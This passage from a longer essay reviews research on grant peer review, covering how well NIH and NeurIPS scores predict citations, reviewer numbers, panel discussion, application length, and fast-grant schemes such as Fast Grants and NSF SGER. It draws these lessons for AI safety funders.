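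The researchers had also excluded one project with exceptionally many citations. It had scored 1.3, on a scale where 1.0 is best, so excluding it made peer review look worse at predicting citations. The exclusion was statistically reasonable, but a funder who hopes that a few grants will matter more than all the others cares most about such projects. Even without it, 30% of the grants accounted for 89% of the programme's citation impact.

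### Only the winners

All these studies follow only funded projects. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that such studies can't test whether scores predict success. They worked at the NIH centre that runs peer review, so they had some stake in this conclusion, but most of the argument is sound.

Part of the problem is range restriction, which weakens a correlation when only a narrow range of scores is studied. They cite a test for trainee pilots whose scores correlated at 0.64 with success in training, but at only 0.18 among the top-scoring 13%. The NIH funded 17% of the applications they examined. The 1% that Fang and colleagues found corresponds to a correlation of 0.09 within the top fifth. A rough correction raises this to about 0.19 across all applications if scores and productivity both follow bell curves, or about 0.4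 if every percentile point matters equally. Because the differences are steepest near the top, 0.19 is probably closer.

No formula can correct for what NIH staff do after the review. In Lindner and Nakamura's data, staff picked about 15% of the funded applications over better-scored ones because they saw promise in them. Staff also negotiate with applicants, who may fix a weak design or drop an unnecessary experiment, so the funded project differs from the one reviewers scored. Budgets and durations changed most for the worst-scored projects. If staff choose the most promising of the poorly scored applications and then improve them, the original scores will look less informative than they were.

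A clean test of whether scores predict success would fund projects at random across the whole range of scores, and nobody had run one when Lindner and Nakamura wrote. But a funder choosing between proposals near its funding line needs to know only whether one at the 12th percentile is more likely to succeed than one at the 17th, not whether scores can separate the best applications from the worst. Studies of funded grants do bear on that narrower question, and they suggest that the difference is tiny.

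### When the funding line moved

In 2009 the US government's economic stimulus gave the NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years. The NIH used some of it to fund applications that had narrowly missed out, so researchers could see what they produced. *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) compared 165 of these with 458 that the NHLBI had funded in the usual way that year.

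| | Above the usual line | Stimulus money |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 458 | 165 |
| Median funding | $1.87 million | $1.03 million |
| Median duration | 4.9 years | 3.0 years |
| Papers by May 2014 | 3,895 | 996 |
| Papers per grant | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Median citation impact per $1 million | 2.03 | 2.15 |

The citation measure adjusts for a paper's subject, type and year. Per dollar, the two groups did about equally well.

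This is good evidence that the funding line didn't separate productive projects from unproductive ones. We can learn much less from it about weak proposals, because staff were choosing near misses that suited a short grant. The NHLBI planned to fund applications from just below the 15th percentile to the 25th if they could make significant advances in two years, with looser limits for newer investigators. Comparing output per dollar also favours small grants if the first million usually buys more than the second, and the larger grants did produce more papers each.

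The comparison could also have missed a real difference. If the usual grants averaged around the 8th percentile and the stimulus grants around the 20th, the economists' estimate implies about 17% fewer citations for the stimulus grants. Even within the middle half of those grants, impact per million dollars ranged from 0.73 to 4.68, so a 17% shortfall would be hard to detect.

*Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) made a wider comparison and did find a shortfall. It studied stimulus grants across the whole NIH, which had funded 3,869 such projects in 2009 alone. The stimulus projects had 13.8% less citation impact per dollar than regular projects, which were 2.2 percentage points more likely to produce a paper in the most-cited 5%. The stimulus projects were no more likely to produce nothing. Nearly all of the difference disappeared when Park and colleagues adjusted for factors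 such as team size, recent grant money and the institution's record of winning grants. Near the funding cutoff, then, reviewers' scores may add little to such easy-to-find facts. This is in tension with the economists' finding that scores contain information beyond the CV, although they compared grants over a much wider range.

### What became of the rejected papers

Conference papers allow a test that grants don't, because authors usually publish rejected papers somewhere else. Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014 had been cited seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, out of 1,264, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad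 at identifying good ones.

The conclusion is a little too simple, because range restriction affects the accepted papers, about a quarter of the total, more than the rejected ones. Under the bell-curve assumption, the relationship among rejected papers would produce a correlation of about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed correlation was only 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so range restriction probably explains some of the difference but not all of it. Many of the 584 missing papers may never have appeared anywhere, and if those were mostly low scorers, the true correlation among rejected papers is higher than 0.22.

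Even so, a correlation of 0.22 leaves about 95% of the variation unexplained, and some of the mistakes were large. For example, the most-cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Reviewers had also answered a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact. Among accepted papers, those answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, higher than for the main score. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25, although nobody had intended it as a prediction. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers then find easier to use. An AI safety funder could easily copy the impact question. I would be more careful about using confidence, since a grantmaker may feel most confident about a proposal that resembles other recent ones.

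### Which proposals lose out

Reviewers' errors aren't all random, and some kinds of proposal lose out again and again.

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at an American medical school and had 142 researchers each score 15 of the 150 proposals, assigned at random. Reviewers and applicants didn't know each other's identities. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel proposals scored lower. In an earlier version of the analysis, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), the same team estimated that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. That drop is enough to push a borderline proposal below the funding cutoff, but not an outstanding one.

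The team could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, and they concede that very novel projects may be worse on average. If so, the reviewers were right about the average but may still have served the funder badly. A project with a 5% chance of changing the field deserves a low score if reviewers are judging whether it will probably work, but a high score if they are judging how much it could matter.

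Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, and the random assignment does show that closeness caused the lower scores here. Differences in closeness accounted for up to 1.1 points on a 10-point scale. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more problems. If an AI safety fund has a specialist in one research area and only generalists in another, it may underrate proposals in the specialist's area.

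Combining reviewers' opinions can make funding decisions more cautious. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that funders usually rank proposals by a simple average, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. In *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2020) report two field experiments in which reviewers became more cautious after seeing other people's scores. Reviewers revised their own scores more in response to lower scores than to higher ones, and concentrated on a proposal's weaknesses rather than its strengths. At a funder where one investigator proposes a grant and a few senior people can object, a single doubt may count for more than it should.

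There is also some evidence against a bias toward safe projects. The economists found that projects with the best NIH scores produced many more of the most-cited papers, which would be unlikely if reviewers rejected every bold idea. Park and colleagues found that the impact of regular projects varied more than that of stimulus projects, so the NIH's first choices weren't especially safe. But neither result covers novel proposals that were never funded, so reviewers could still be biased against novelty.

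### What citations miss

Nearly every result so far uses citations as the measure of success. Lindner and Nakamura object that scientists often cite papers to persuade their readers, and that they cite striking positive results far more often than equally relevant weak or negative ones. Some studies with over 1,000 citations have proved impossible to reproduce. Reviewers may also share the tastes of the people who later cite the work, in which case a correlation between scores and citations partly reflects those shared tastes.

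Guthrie and colleagues (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, describe a British government report's concern that applied researchers publish in specialist journals and so get less credit than basic researchers. But they say the evidence of unfairness to applied research is weak.

The mismatch between citations and usefulness is probably larger in AI safety. A test for dangerous abilities may succeed if three companies run it before releasing their models, even if few academics cite it. A finding that a popular safety method fails could save researchers years of effort but attract less attention than the method did. A paper may also be heavily cited because people used it to make models more capable, which a safety funder might consider harmful. Citations also arrive slowly. The NeurIPS follow-up took seven years, and funders who expect transformative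 AI sooner than that can't wait that long for feedback.

When a safety funder makes a grant, it could instead write down what it expects the work to have produced in a year and who should be using it. Someone who wasn't involved in the decision could later check whether that happened. This would be a cruder measure than a citation count, but closer to what the funder wants.

### Screening or ranking?

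The evidence supports screening out weak proposals better than it supports ranking strong ones, though less directly than people often assume. The NeurIPS follow-up supports screening, and Wang found that among papers rejected from another machine learning conference, those with the highest average scores later drew more citations than a random selection would have. Fang and colleagues report general agreement that reviewers can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones.

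The economists' results seem to show the opposite. Scores predicted the most-cited papers but didn't help funders avoid the least-cited ones. However, nearly all the grants in that study had already beaten most of their competitors, so the economists had few truly weak projects to examine. Funders rarely pay for proposals they think are bad. Until a funder backs a random sample of them, nobody can say how many good projects screening rejects.

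Researchers have done much more testing of how well scores rank the proposals that pass screening. Scores do this poorly, except for the top few percent. An AI safety funder can reasonably reject a proposal with a very low score and quickly approve one with an exceptional score. When two sound proposals are ranked a few places apart, their scores give little reason to prefer the higher-ranked one.

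## How much accuracy does longer review buy?

If reviewers can hardly rank the sound proposals, a funder might try reviewing them more carefully. It could ask more people, let them discuss the proposals, require longer applications, or talk to the applicants and to people who have worked with them. These all take time, but they do different things. Extra readers reduce the noise in a judgment, while a call to a former colleague can turn up facts that aren't in the proposal.

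### More reviewers

We can calculate the gain in advance only for extra reviewers, using the Spearman–Brown formula. If a single reviewer has a reliability of 0.2, near the bottom of the range for the Norwegian funders, three reviewers together have a reliability of (3 × 0.2) / (1 + 2 × 0.2), or 0.43, and ten have 0.71.

If proposal quality follows a bell curve and a funder picks the 10% of proposals with the highest average scores, a funder that could measure quality perfectly would pick proposals whose average quality is 1.75 standard deviations above the pool's mean. With noisy scores, this advantage is multiplied by the square root of the average score's reliability, because that square root is the correlation between the average score and quality.

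| Reviewers per proposal | Reliability of their average | Winners' average quality (standard deviations above the pool) | Readings for 500 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 500 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.01 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 1.15 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 1.31 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 5,000 |

Going from one reviewer to three adds 0.36 standard deviations and requires 1,000 more readings. Going from three to ten adds slightly less and requires another 3,500.

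"Quality" here means the average score a proposal would get if every possible reviewer judged it, but that consensus predicts later success only weakly. After a rough correction, the correlation between scores and productivity in the NIH data was 0.19 across all applications. Those scores were also noisy, so the underlying consensus might correlate with success at about 0.3. If so, the winners' later success would average 0.24, 0.34 and 0.44 standard deviations above the pool with one, three and ten reviewers, respectively.

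The last seven reviewers add a tenth of a standard deviation. Research results vary enormously, so even that small a difference can matter. In the economists' NIH data, it was 57 citations, about a fifth of the average grant's total. I wouldn't trust the exact figure, because citations are far from normally distributed, but the gain could be worth having on large grants. If one proposal in ten is funded, the gain requires 70 extra readings per winner.

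A funder doesn't have to spread those readings evenly. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council studied a scheme in which most applications get four or five assessments. According to its *Report of the work of the Peer Review Analysis Committee*, dropping one assessment could have changed the outcome for 12% of applications in 2019 and 14% in 2020. The other applications were far enough from the funding line that no single assessment decided the outcome. It makes sense to read every application two or three times and get more opinions only on the close calls. The funder should decide beforehand what counts as close, or a grantmaker who likes a proposal can keep seeking opinions until someone agrees.

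Correcting scores for reviewers' strictness may take even less effort. Among NHMRC's early- and mid-career applicants in 2019, differences between applications accounted for 31.6% of the variation in scores, reviewers' strictness accounted for 26.1%, and noise made up the rest. If NHMRC could remove the effect of strictness completely, one reviewer's reliability would rise from 0.32 to 0.43. The Spearman–Brown formula implies that five corrected reviewers would then be as reliable as eight uncorrected ones, with no extra reading.

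Adjusting scores for how harshly each reviewer scores is imperfect, because a reviewer with a low average may have received weak applications. NHMRC's reviewers scored about 31 applications each in 2019, which is enough to estimate a reviewer's harshness fairly well. Adjusting their scores would have changed the outcome for 5 to 6% of applications, but NHMRC couldn't tell whether the new decisions would have been better.

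### Is four enough?

*Influence of external peer reviewer scores for funding applications* (Sorrell, Mcardle and colleagues, 2018) is the usual source for the claim that using more than four reviewers is a waste. The study covered 280 shortlisted applications to Britain's National Institute for Health Research. Between three and nine outside reviewers scored each application before a board decided whether to fund it. A single reviewer's score distinguished funded from rejected applications with an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the mean score.

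| Outside reviewers | AUC of their mean score | 95% interval | Number of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.75 | 0.59–0.91 | 38 |
| Five | 0.76 | 0.66–0.87 | 82 |
| Six | 0.68 | 0.56–0.80 | 79 |
| Seven to nine | 0.80 | 0.67–0.92 | 57 |

The study found no benefit from using more than four reviewers, but it was far too small to detect one. If the Spearman–Brown formula held exactly, with a single-reviewer reliability of 0.2, going from four reviewers to seven would raise the AUC only from 0.75 to about 0.78. The study's intervals are many times wider than that increase. The number of reviewers also wasn't random, since more expensive projects tended to get slightly more.

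The board had also read the reviewers' scores before it decided, so the AUC measures how closely the board followed them. A board could ignore its fifth reviewer even if that reviewer was right. The result gives this board a reason not to collect opinions it won't use, but it doesn't show that four opinions are as accurate as eight.

Other recommendations for the number of reviewers vary. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (Bieri, Roser and colleagues, 2021) cites one analysis that found five reviewers to be the best trade-off and another in which reliability was greatest with about ten. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves and colleagues) cites an estimate that high precision at the NIH would take 38,416 reviews per grant, but that assumes more precision than any funder needs. The number equals (1.96 / 0.01)², which is how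 many reviews it takes to estimate an average score to within a hundredth of a point when scores have a standard deviation of one point.

The right number of reviewers depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so no single number suits all AI safety grants. Adding a second reviewer helps more than adding any later one. A typical Coefficient grant now has one investigator and one approver, but the approver adds less than a second independent reviewer would because they start from the investigator's write-up.

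### Talking it over

Discussion should help if reviewers know different things. In the most direct test, a Finnish study, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that judged the same 65 applications. According to Wang's summary, the two panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the simple averages of their members' earlier scores.

For *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers and filmed them discussing grant applications in four panels. Much of the same team later published the 2018 experiment that found zero agreement. The panels shared a pool of 25 real applications, and each discussed only its better-scored half, for about 15 minutes per application. Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for the level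 expected by chance.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a panel | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Agreement between panels | 0.23 | −0.05 |

Scores converged within each panel but diverged between panels. For example, two panels had each given one application an average score of 3, on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst. In one panel, the three assigned reviewers had just announced final scores of 4 when the chair remarked that they had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very high score. All three changed their scores to 5, while the other panel finished at 3.

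Part of the rise in agreement within panels comes from the procedure. The three assigned reviewers announce their scores, and NIH rules call for the other members to score within that range or say openly that they won't. The evidence that agreement falls between panels is weaker, because only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel. I think discussion doesn't make panels agree more with each other, but I'm less sure that it makes them agree less. Either way, panel members who end up agreeing will probably be more confident than they should be.

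Discussion changes some decisions. Wang reports that Carpenter and colleagues (2015) found it moved about one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often downward than upward. Bieri and colleagues cite another study that found 11%. Moving one application in ten can change a large share of the winners. If a funder has 100 applications and 20 grants, and discussion moves six applications down and four up, six of the original 20 winners lose their grants. These figures don't show whether the replacements were better.

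Bieri and colleagues examined what a funder would lose by skipping panel meetings. They compared panels' decisions on 134 fellowship applications to the Swiss National Science Foundation with a ranking based only on two panel members' scores. The two methods agreed on 87% of applications. On the 67 that the panels had discussed, they agreed on 73%, while random choice would have given about 50%. Adding a third reviewer from outside the panel lowered agreement on the discussed applications to 64%.

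Even the 73% overstates how closely the shortcut matches the panel, because the two scorers also sat on the panel and could argue for their own views there. But a second panel might not have matched the first any better. Bieri and colleagues cite earlier studies in which two independent panels agreed on 65 to 83% of applications. Skipping the meetings would have saved the Swiss funder 31 hours of meeting time and 55% of its evaluation costs in 2019, and applicants would have heard back at least a month sooner.

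NHMRC has largely dropped panel meetings for its two biggest schemes, partly because it found that discussion had only a modest effect on scores. It now shows each reviewer the other reviewers' comments. This seems a good compromise for an AI safety fund. If one reviewer knows that somebody has already tried the idea, the others should know too, but a written comment is enough to tell them. Reviewers should write down their own scores before reading the comments.

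### Longer applications

Applicants do most of the work that a long form requires. Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (*On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, 2013) surveyed researchers who had applied to NHMRC's main grant scheme in March 2012. A proposal took an average of 34 working days. Across all 3,727 proposals, this came to about 550 working years, or AU$66 million in salaries, equal to 14% of the scheme's budget. NHMRC funded 731 of them, so applicants did about nine months of work for each grant awarded. A Canadian survey that Herbert and colleagues cite found that a proposal took 169 hours, or about 23 working days.

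Extra time didn't seem to help the applicants. For each additional ten days the lead researcher spent, the chance of success was 9% lower, with an interval from 22% lower to 4% higher. This doesn't prove the time was useless, because researchers with weaker ideas may need longer to write them up. Nearly all the applicants had also spent weeks on their proposals, so we can't infer how they would have done with only a day. But the forms clearly held a lot that reviewers didn't need. Proposals were 80 to 120 pages long, and the key scientific information took up nine pages.

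*Using simplified peer review processes to fund research* (Herbert, Graves and colleagues, 2015) tested shorter proposals with smaller panels. Bieri and colleagues put the agreement with the standard process at about 75%. Much of that agreement could be due to chance. At a funder that backs one proposal in five, two random draws would agree on 68% of proposals, since most would be rejected both times. But 75% is also in the middle of the range for two full panels judging the same applications. The short process may well be worse than the long one, but the long one is too inconsistent to be a good standard for judging it.

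The Australian Centre for Health Services Innovation ran a real scheme that limited proposals to 1,200 words. It offered up to AU$80,000 for projects of up to a year and didn't ask for evidence of past research. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* (Barnett, Herbert and colleagues, 2015) reports that applicants spent an average of seven days on a proposal, and half spent five days or less. All applicants had a decision within eight weeks. Across four rounds the centre funded 21 of 228 eligible proposals.

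The scheme shows that a funder can run a competition this way, but it had no comparison group, and Barnett and colleagues don't report how the projects turned out. Technopolis' *Review of Peer Review* (2023), written for Britain's national research funder, credits the short form with raising success rates from 6% to 16%. That is probably a mistake, because the centre funded five or six projects in every round. The rate rose because eligible applications fell by more than half.

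A simpler form doesn't always save time. NHMRC later cut the number of fields in its online form, but Barnett, Graves and colleagues (2015) found in *The impact of a streamlined funding application process on application time* that the average time per application went up. Medical Xpress' *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process* (2015) reports that the total time spent on applications rose from 574 working years in 2012 to 614 in 2014. This makes sense if applicants are competing. A researcher who saves a day on paperwork would naturally spend it improving the research plan, because rivals will be improving theirs.

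A funder can save applicants time by asking most of them for very little. If a first-stage form takes a fraction s of the work of a full application, and the funder rejects a fraction p of applicants at that stage, the average applicant does s + (1 − p) of the work of a full application. Herbert and colleagues suggested a first stage that takes a quarter of the time and rejects 30% of proposals. That gives 0.25 + 0.70 = 0.95, a saving of only 5%. To save substantially more, the funder has to reject many more people at the first stage or ask for much less in the form.

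AI safety funders already do fairly well at limiting the time applicants spend. If 500 people each spend an hour on a first form and the funder invites 50 of them to spend 20 hours on the rest, the total is 1,500 hours. Asking everyone for 20 hours would take 10,000. The difference is especially important for small grants. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines 300 people each spending a day applying for a single one-year fellowship. Together, they use more research time than the fellowship funds.

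The risk is that reviewers reject strong applicants early. The evidence that reviewers can recognise weak work comes from complete papers and full applications, not 300-word summaries. Technopolis notes the concern that a short outline may not give reviewers enough information to judge. A funder that rejects 90% of applicants based on a few paragraphs could check for this by inviting a few of the rejected applicants, chosen at random, to submit full applications and seeing whether any reach the final list.

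### Reading time, interviews and references

None of these studies varied review time to test whether longer review improved judgement; they mostly recorded how long reviewers took. In the 1,200-word scheme, reviewers spent an average of 36 minutes on each proposal, ranging from 15 to 105, and then ten minutes discussing it. At the American biomedical programme in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, panels of about ten people averaged 25 applications in two days. With eight-hour days, that is 38 minutes per application, or more than six hours of expert time. The full NHMRC process expected each panel member to read and rank 50 to 100 of those 80-to-120-page proposals. I doubt many members read every page. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, which draws on 105 papers, describes a "remarkable paucity of evidence" about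 the efficiency of grant review.

These times are far shorter than a one-to-three-month investigation. Ten people reading a short proposal for 36 minutes each would spend six hours in total. Extra readers (or perhaps AI systems) can reduce noise with little added time, and they can all read in the same week. The difficulty is finding ten people who understand the work and haven't already discussed it with each other.

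Interviews are common, but Technopolis found limited research on whether they lead to better funding decisions. It cites one study in which the interview stage had a significant effect on who won funding, but an interview can have a big effect by rewarding people who speak well. Technopolis warns that the format may count against applicants who are nervous, introverted or not native speakers. The Australian short-proposal scheme interviewed 40 teams for 20 minutes each and funded 21, but nobody knows whether those were the better teams.

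Wellcome, the large British medical research foundation, has cut back on interviews because they take so much time. Most funders that use interviews hold them last, when few applicants remain. Written scores are also least useful for separating proposals at that stage, so it makes sense to seek a different kind of information then.

The biggest gap in this evidence is reference checks, which AI safety grantmakers rely on heavily and none of the trials above tested. References can probably reveal things that extra reviewers can't. Suppose an applicant abandoned their last two projects halfway through and the proposal doesn't mention it. Ten reviewers will agree more closely than three about how good the plan looks, but they will all misjudge whether it will get done. An honest former colleague could correct that in half an hour. But referees may be friends of the applicant, and in such a small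 field they may also want money from the same funder.

A funder can measure how often its calls change its decisions by having the investigator write down a provisional decision before calling anyone and compare it with the final one. It can't easily measure whether the calls make its decisions more accurate, because it makes too few grants and waits too long for results. If the calls reverse one decision in five, they may be the most useful part of the investigation, but if they reverse one in a hundred, the funder could skip them for small grants and lose very little.

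## What did fast grants achieve in other sciences?

Some funders have already cut review down to a short form and a few quick readings. One was Fast Grants, which funded Covid-19 research in the first year of the pandemic. According to Fortune (2023), it began in March 2020 with a five-minute call between Patrick Collison, the chief executive of Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who worried that the NIH was moving too slowly. With the bioengineer Patrick Hsu, they set up Fast Grants to make rapid grants, which a funder decides in days or a few weeks, usually from a short application.

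### A few minutes per proposal

In an account published with the venture capital firm a16z (2021), Fast Grants' founders say they launched the program about ten days after having the idea. The application form took less than half an hour, and they promised an answer within 48 hours and the money a few days later. Under the rules in Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*, grants ran from $10,000 to $500,000. Applicants had to run an academic lab and already be working on something that could help with the pandemic within six months. Winners could spend the money on any Covid-19 research. In return, they sent a short monthly email and made drafts of their papers public.

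The founders of Fast Grants expected a few hundred applications at most but received 4,000 within a week. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* reports that 20 referees split them up and within days committed about $21 million to 127 projects, roughly 3% of the applications. Fast Grants then stopped taking applications until July, when it reopened with a 14-day limit. By then many of the obvious projects had started, and the founders thought new ones often deserved a closer look. In 2020 they raised more than $50 million and made more than 260 grants, averaging about $190,000 each.

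Not every applicant heard within 48 hours. Borthwick (2022) reports in *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* that a professor of paediatrics in Toronto applied on 6 April, got approval on 16 April and had the money on 20 April, which is still very quick.

The founders estimate that each reviewer worked for 20 to 40 hours. With more than 6,000 applications, that is at most eight minutes of combined reviewer time per application. A single reviewer in the Australian short-proposal scheme spent more than four times as long on each one. Applicants saved even more time. They spent half an hour on each application, or about 12 hours for every grant awarded, compared with nine months at the NHMRC.

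In a few minutes, a reviewer can check who the applicant is and whether the idea makes sense, but not much else. The founders had hoped to find good work outside the most famous universities, and their scoring ignored reputation, so they were surprised when a large share of the money went to the top twenty institutions. Edward Mills of McMaster University, who received the largest grant, told Borthwick that Fast Grants had succeeded by backing people with a record of high productivity. InfluenceWatch reports that several other scientists, including infectious disease specialists, doubted that such hasty review could produce well-constructed studies.

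The founders doubt that more reviewing time would have changed their decisions much. That may be true for the same reviewers, but different reviewers would probably have chosen many different projects, as the NeurIPS committees did when selecting special presentations. Since there were thousands of serious applications, those projects might have done just as much good.

### What the winners said

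The founders later surveyed the recipients. According to the a16z account, 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without it. The founders don't say how many recipients responded.

If the 64% is accurate, the scheme had a very large counterfactual effect (the difference its grants made compared with what would have happened without them). But the figure comes from scientists describing a funder that had just paid them and might do so again. Asparouhova (2023), in *Early stage funding markets for science*, interviewed recipients of several new funding schemes, and many of them also said that their work would not have happened otherwise. Recipients have good reason to say this, and may well believe it, even if they would have found another funder within months.

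The more than 5,700 rejected applicants would have made a useful comparison. The founders could have asked those who narrowly missed out whether they did the work anyway. If half had, the 64% figure would be hard to believe.

The founders of Fast Grants think it quite possible that most recipients would have found the money eventually. Their best guess is that the program brought some quite important work forward by perhaps six months. This fits an informal poll that Cowen described to Inside Philanthropy, in which many applicants expected to wait four to six months for money from elsewhere.

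Speeding up work only helps if the work turns out to be useful, and much of what Fast Grants funded probably didn't affect the pandemic. A donor who gave the scheme $100,000 spent about an hour looking through its early projects and estimated that half of them concerned vaccines. The founders say Fast Grants had no effect on how soon vaccines arrived. A large part of the early spending therefore went to vaccine work while other groups developed the vaccines that succeeded. This isn't evidence of bad judgement, because nobody could have known in April 2020 which vaccines would succeed. The donor still wrote in *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 2* that with hindsight it would have been better to give more, but based this on what extra money would probably have done and didn't trace the results of the grants.

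Speed probably mattered more for Mills's project, the TOGETHER trial, which tested existing drugs on Covid-19 patients. Mills said the quick money helped the team start in Brazil and recruit patients. A trial like this has to recruit while many people are falling ill, so a six-month delay could have left it with too few patients. By January 2022 the trial had evaluated 11 treatments, and its researchers had reported that the antidepressant fluvoxamine reduced hospital admissions by up to 30%.

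Fast Grants also had an unusually clear goal. Its reviewers looked for cheap projects that would quickly help against one disease, and the founders say they picked the most obvious bets. AI safety funders, some of whom have run fast schemes too, often have to decide which problem matters before they can judge whether a project would help solve it. They also get more applications from people without a lab or a long publication record, and reviewers can learn much less about these applicants from a few minutes' reading.

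### What early money did for a saliva test

SalivaDirect, a Covid-19 test from the Yale School of Public Health, is the success the founders mention most. Standard tests needed a swab from deep in the nose, a trained person to take it, and a laboratory step to extract the virus's genetic material. The Yale team used saliva and replaced the extraction with an enzyme and a few minutes of heating. Laboratories could buy the ingredients from many suppliers for $1.21 to $4.39 per test.

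The founders of Fast Grants say the Yale team couldn't get timely money from its own university, although Yale has an endowment of over $30 billion. George Mason University's *Yale-sponsored COVID-19 test was partially funded by Fast Grant program* (2020) suggests that the test might not have been possible without the grant. George Mason ran Fast Grants, so it had an interest in crediting the program. The article also says that the National Basketball Association (NBA) and its players' union paid for part of the work.

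The NBA approached the Yale team in mid-May, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *FDA issues EUA for NBA-funded COVID-19 saliva test*. Fast Grants opened on 7 April, so its money arrived at most about six weeks earlier. If the NBA would have funded the project from the beginning, the grant saved at most those six weeks. But the NBA came because Yale already had a new test that needed validating. Without the early money, Yale might have had no test to show the NBA, and the grant's effect would then be much larger than six weeks.

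The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the test in August. It was the fifth saliva test the agency had authorised (Fortune, 2020), so saliva testing would have gone ahead without it. Its main advantage was that it relied less on particular supplies.

Wyllie, Choate and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable solutions for global health*, report that by May 2024 more than 200 laboratories had used the method for over 6.5 million tests. Wyllie, who helped lead the Yale project, and her colleagues attribute this uptake mostly to decisions made after the first funding. They published the method openly, the FDA let Yale approve and supervise the laboratories itself, and the team then helped each laboratory get started. In a 2021 survey, laboratories said they had joined for the freedom to choose supplies, the authorised test, the use of saliva and the support. Fast Grants probably deserves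 credit for getting the project going early, but not for all 6.5 million tests. Its founders also chose this example from more than 260 grants, knowing how it had turned out.

### Small grants without outside review

From 1990 to 2006, the NSF made quick grants through its Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER), which let staff approve modest projects without outside review. A scientist usually talked to an NSF programme officer before sending in a few pages. The NSF made 4,972 of these grants for $284 million, or about $57,000 each. In 2005 it approved 76% of SGER proposals, more than three times the rate for externally reviewed proposals, because the conversations had already discouraged unsuitable applicants.

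In *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, Wagner and Alexander (2013) assessed the scheme under a contract with the NSF. They interviewed staff, examined citations and surveyed more than 4,000 grantees, 80% of whom replied. One grant from the early 1990s supported work on reading DNA's sequence by passing it through tiny holes called nanopores, an idea nobody had yet proposed in a refereed journal. The researchers showed that a nanopore could detect DNA and RNA and measure the length of the molecules, and a research community grew out of the idea.

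Wagner and Alexander's main finding is that more than 10% of the grants led to transformative results, compared with the roughly 3% that a National Academies report suggested expecting from research projects. The 10% figure is hard to accept as it stands, because they describe these successes as "creating whole new fields of scientific inquiry", and 10% of 4,972 grants would mean about 500 such successes. They found their example cases through grantees and NSF officials who called the work potentially transformative, then checked its significance using citations and other documents. There was no control group, so ordinary NSF grants might also have reached 10% if judged the same way.

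They also thought a 10% success rate was too high for a scheme meant to take risks, and concluded that staff had been too cautious. If a lower rate would have suggested poor choices and a higher one even more caution, a funder can't learn much from the success rate about how well its staff chose.

The follow-up grants are more informative. Two thirds of the grantees who answered had based a regular NSF proposal on their results or planned to. Of those known to have submitted one, 73% had already won funding, compared with a success rate of less than 25% for reviewed proposals in general. Part of this gap is selection, since scientists whose first idea had failed were less likely to apply again. Still, it suggests that funders could sensibly use small grants to pay for first results, so that reviewers can judge those instead of untested ideas.

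SGER's record provides little evidence about speed, however. Staff could also use it for urgent work, such as collecting data after a hurricane, but urgent grants were less than 5% of the total in any year, and Wagner and Alexander left them out of the cases they studied. They mainly evaluated the judgement of programme officers who knew their field and helped to shape the projects. Those officers were more like an AI safety grantmaker working with a founder than a Fast Grants reviewer assessing many written applications.

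The NSF replaced SGER with two schemes, EAGER for untested ideas and RAPID for urgent events. Asparouhova reports that RAPID spending rose from $11.5 million in 2019 to $120.1 million in 2020, and that the NSF could respond faster because the scheme already existed. But staff have never used these grants as much as they could. SGER took up about 0.6% of the NSF's budget when the limit was 5%. *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation* (Lang, 2024) found that EAGER and RAPID together stayed below 3% even in 2020. Wagner and Alexander suspect that the NSF didn't reward staff for taking risks. The NSF has since raised the maximum grant to $300,000 for RAPID and $400,000 for EAGER, according to Granted AI, but higher limits won't help much if staff are reluctant to use the schemes.

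Lang runs a much smaller programme at the Experiment Foundation, where individual scientists whom he calls "science angels" choose the projects. In three years it made about 250 grants, mostly under $10,000, with a few dozen angels and one half-time employee. This shows that a tiny organisation can make a lot of grants, but Lang's essay, which is also an appeal for donations, doesn't report what came of them. He argues for small grants partly because an experienced funder told him she saw no correlation between a project's size and its success. One person's impression would be a weak basis for splitting up a large budget.

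### How much of this was speed?

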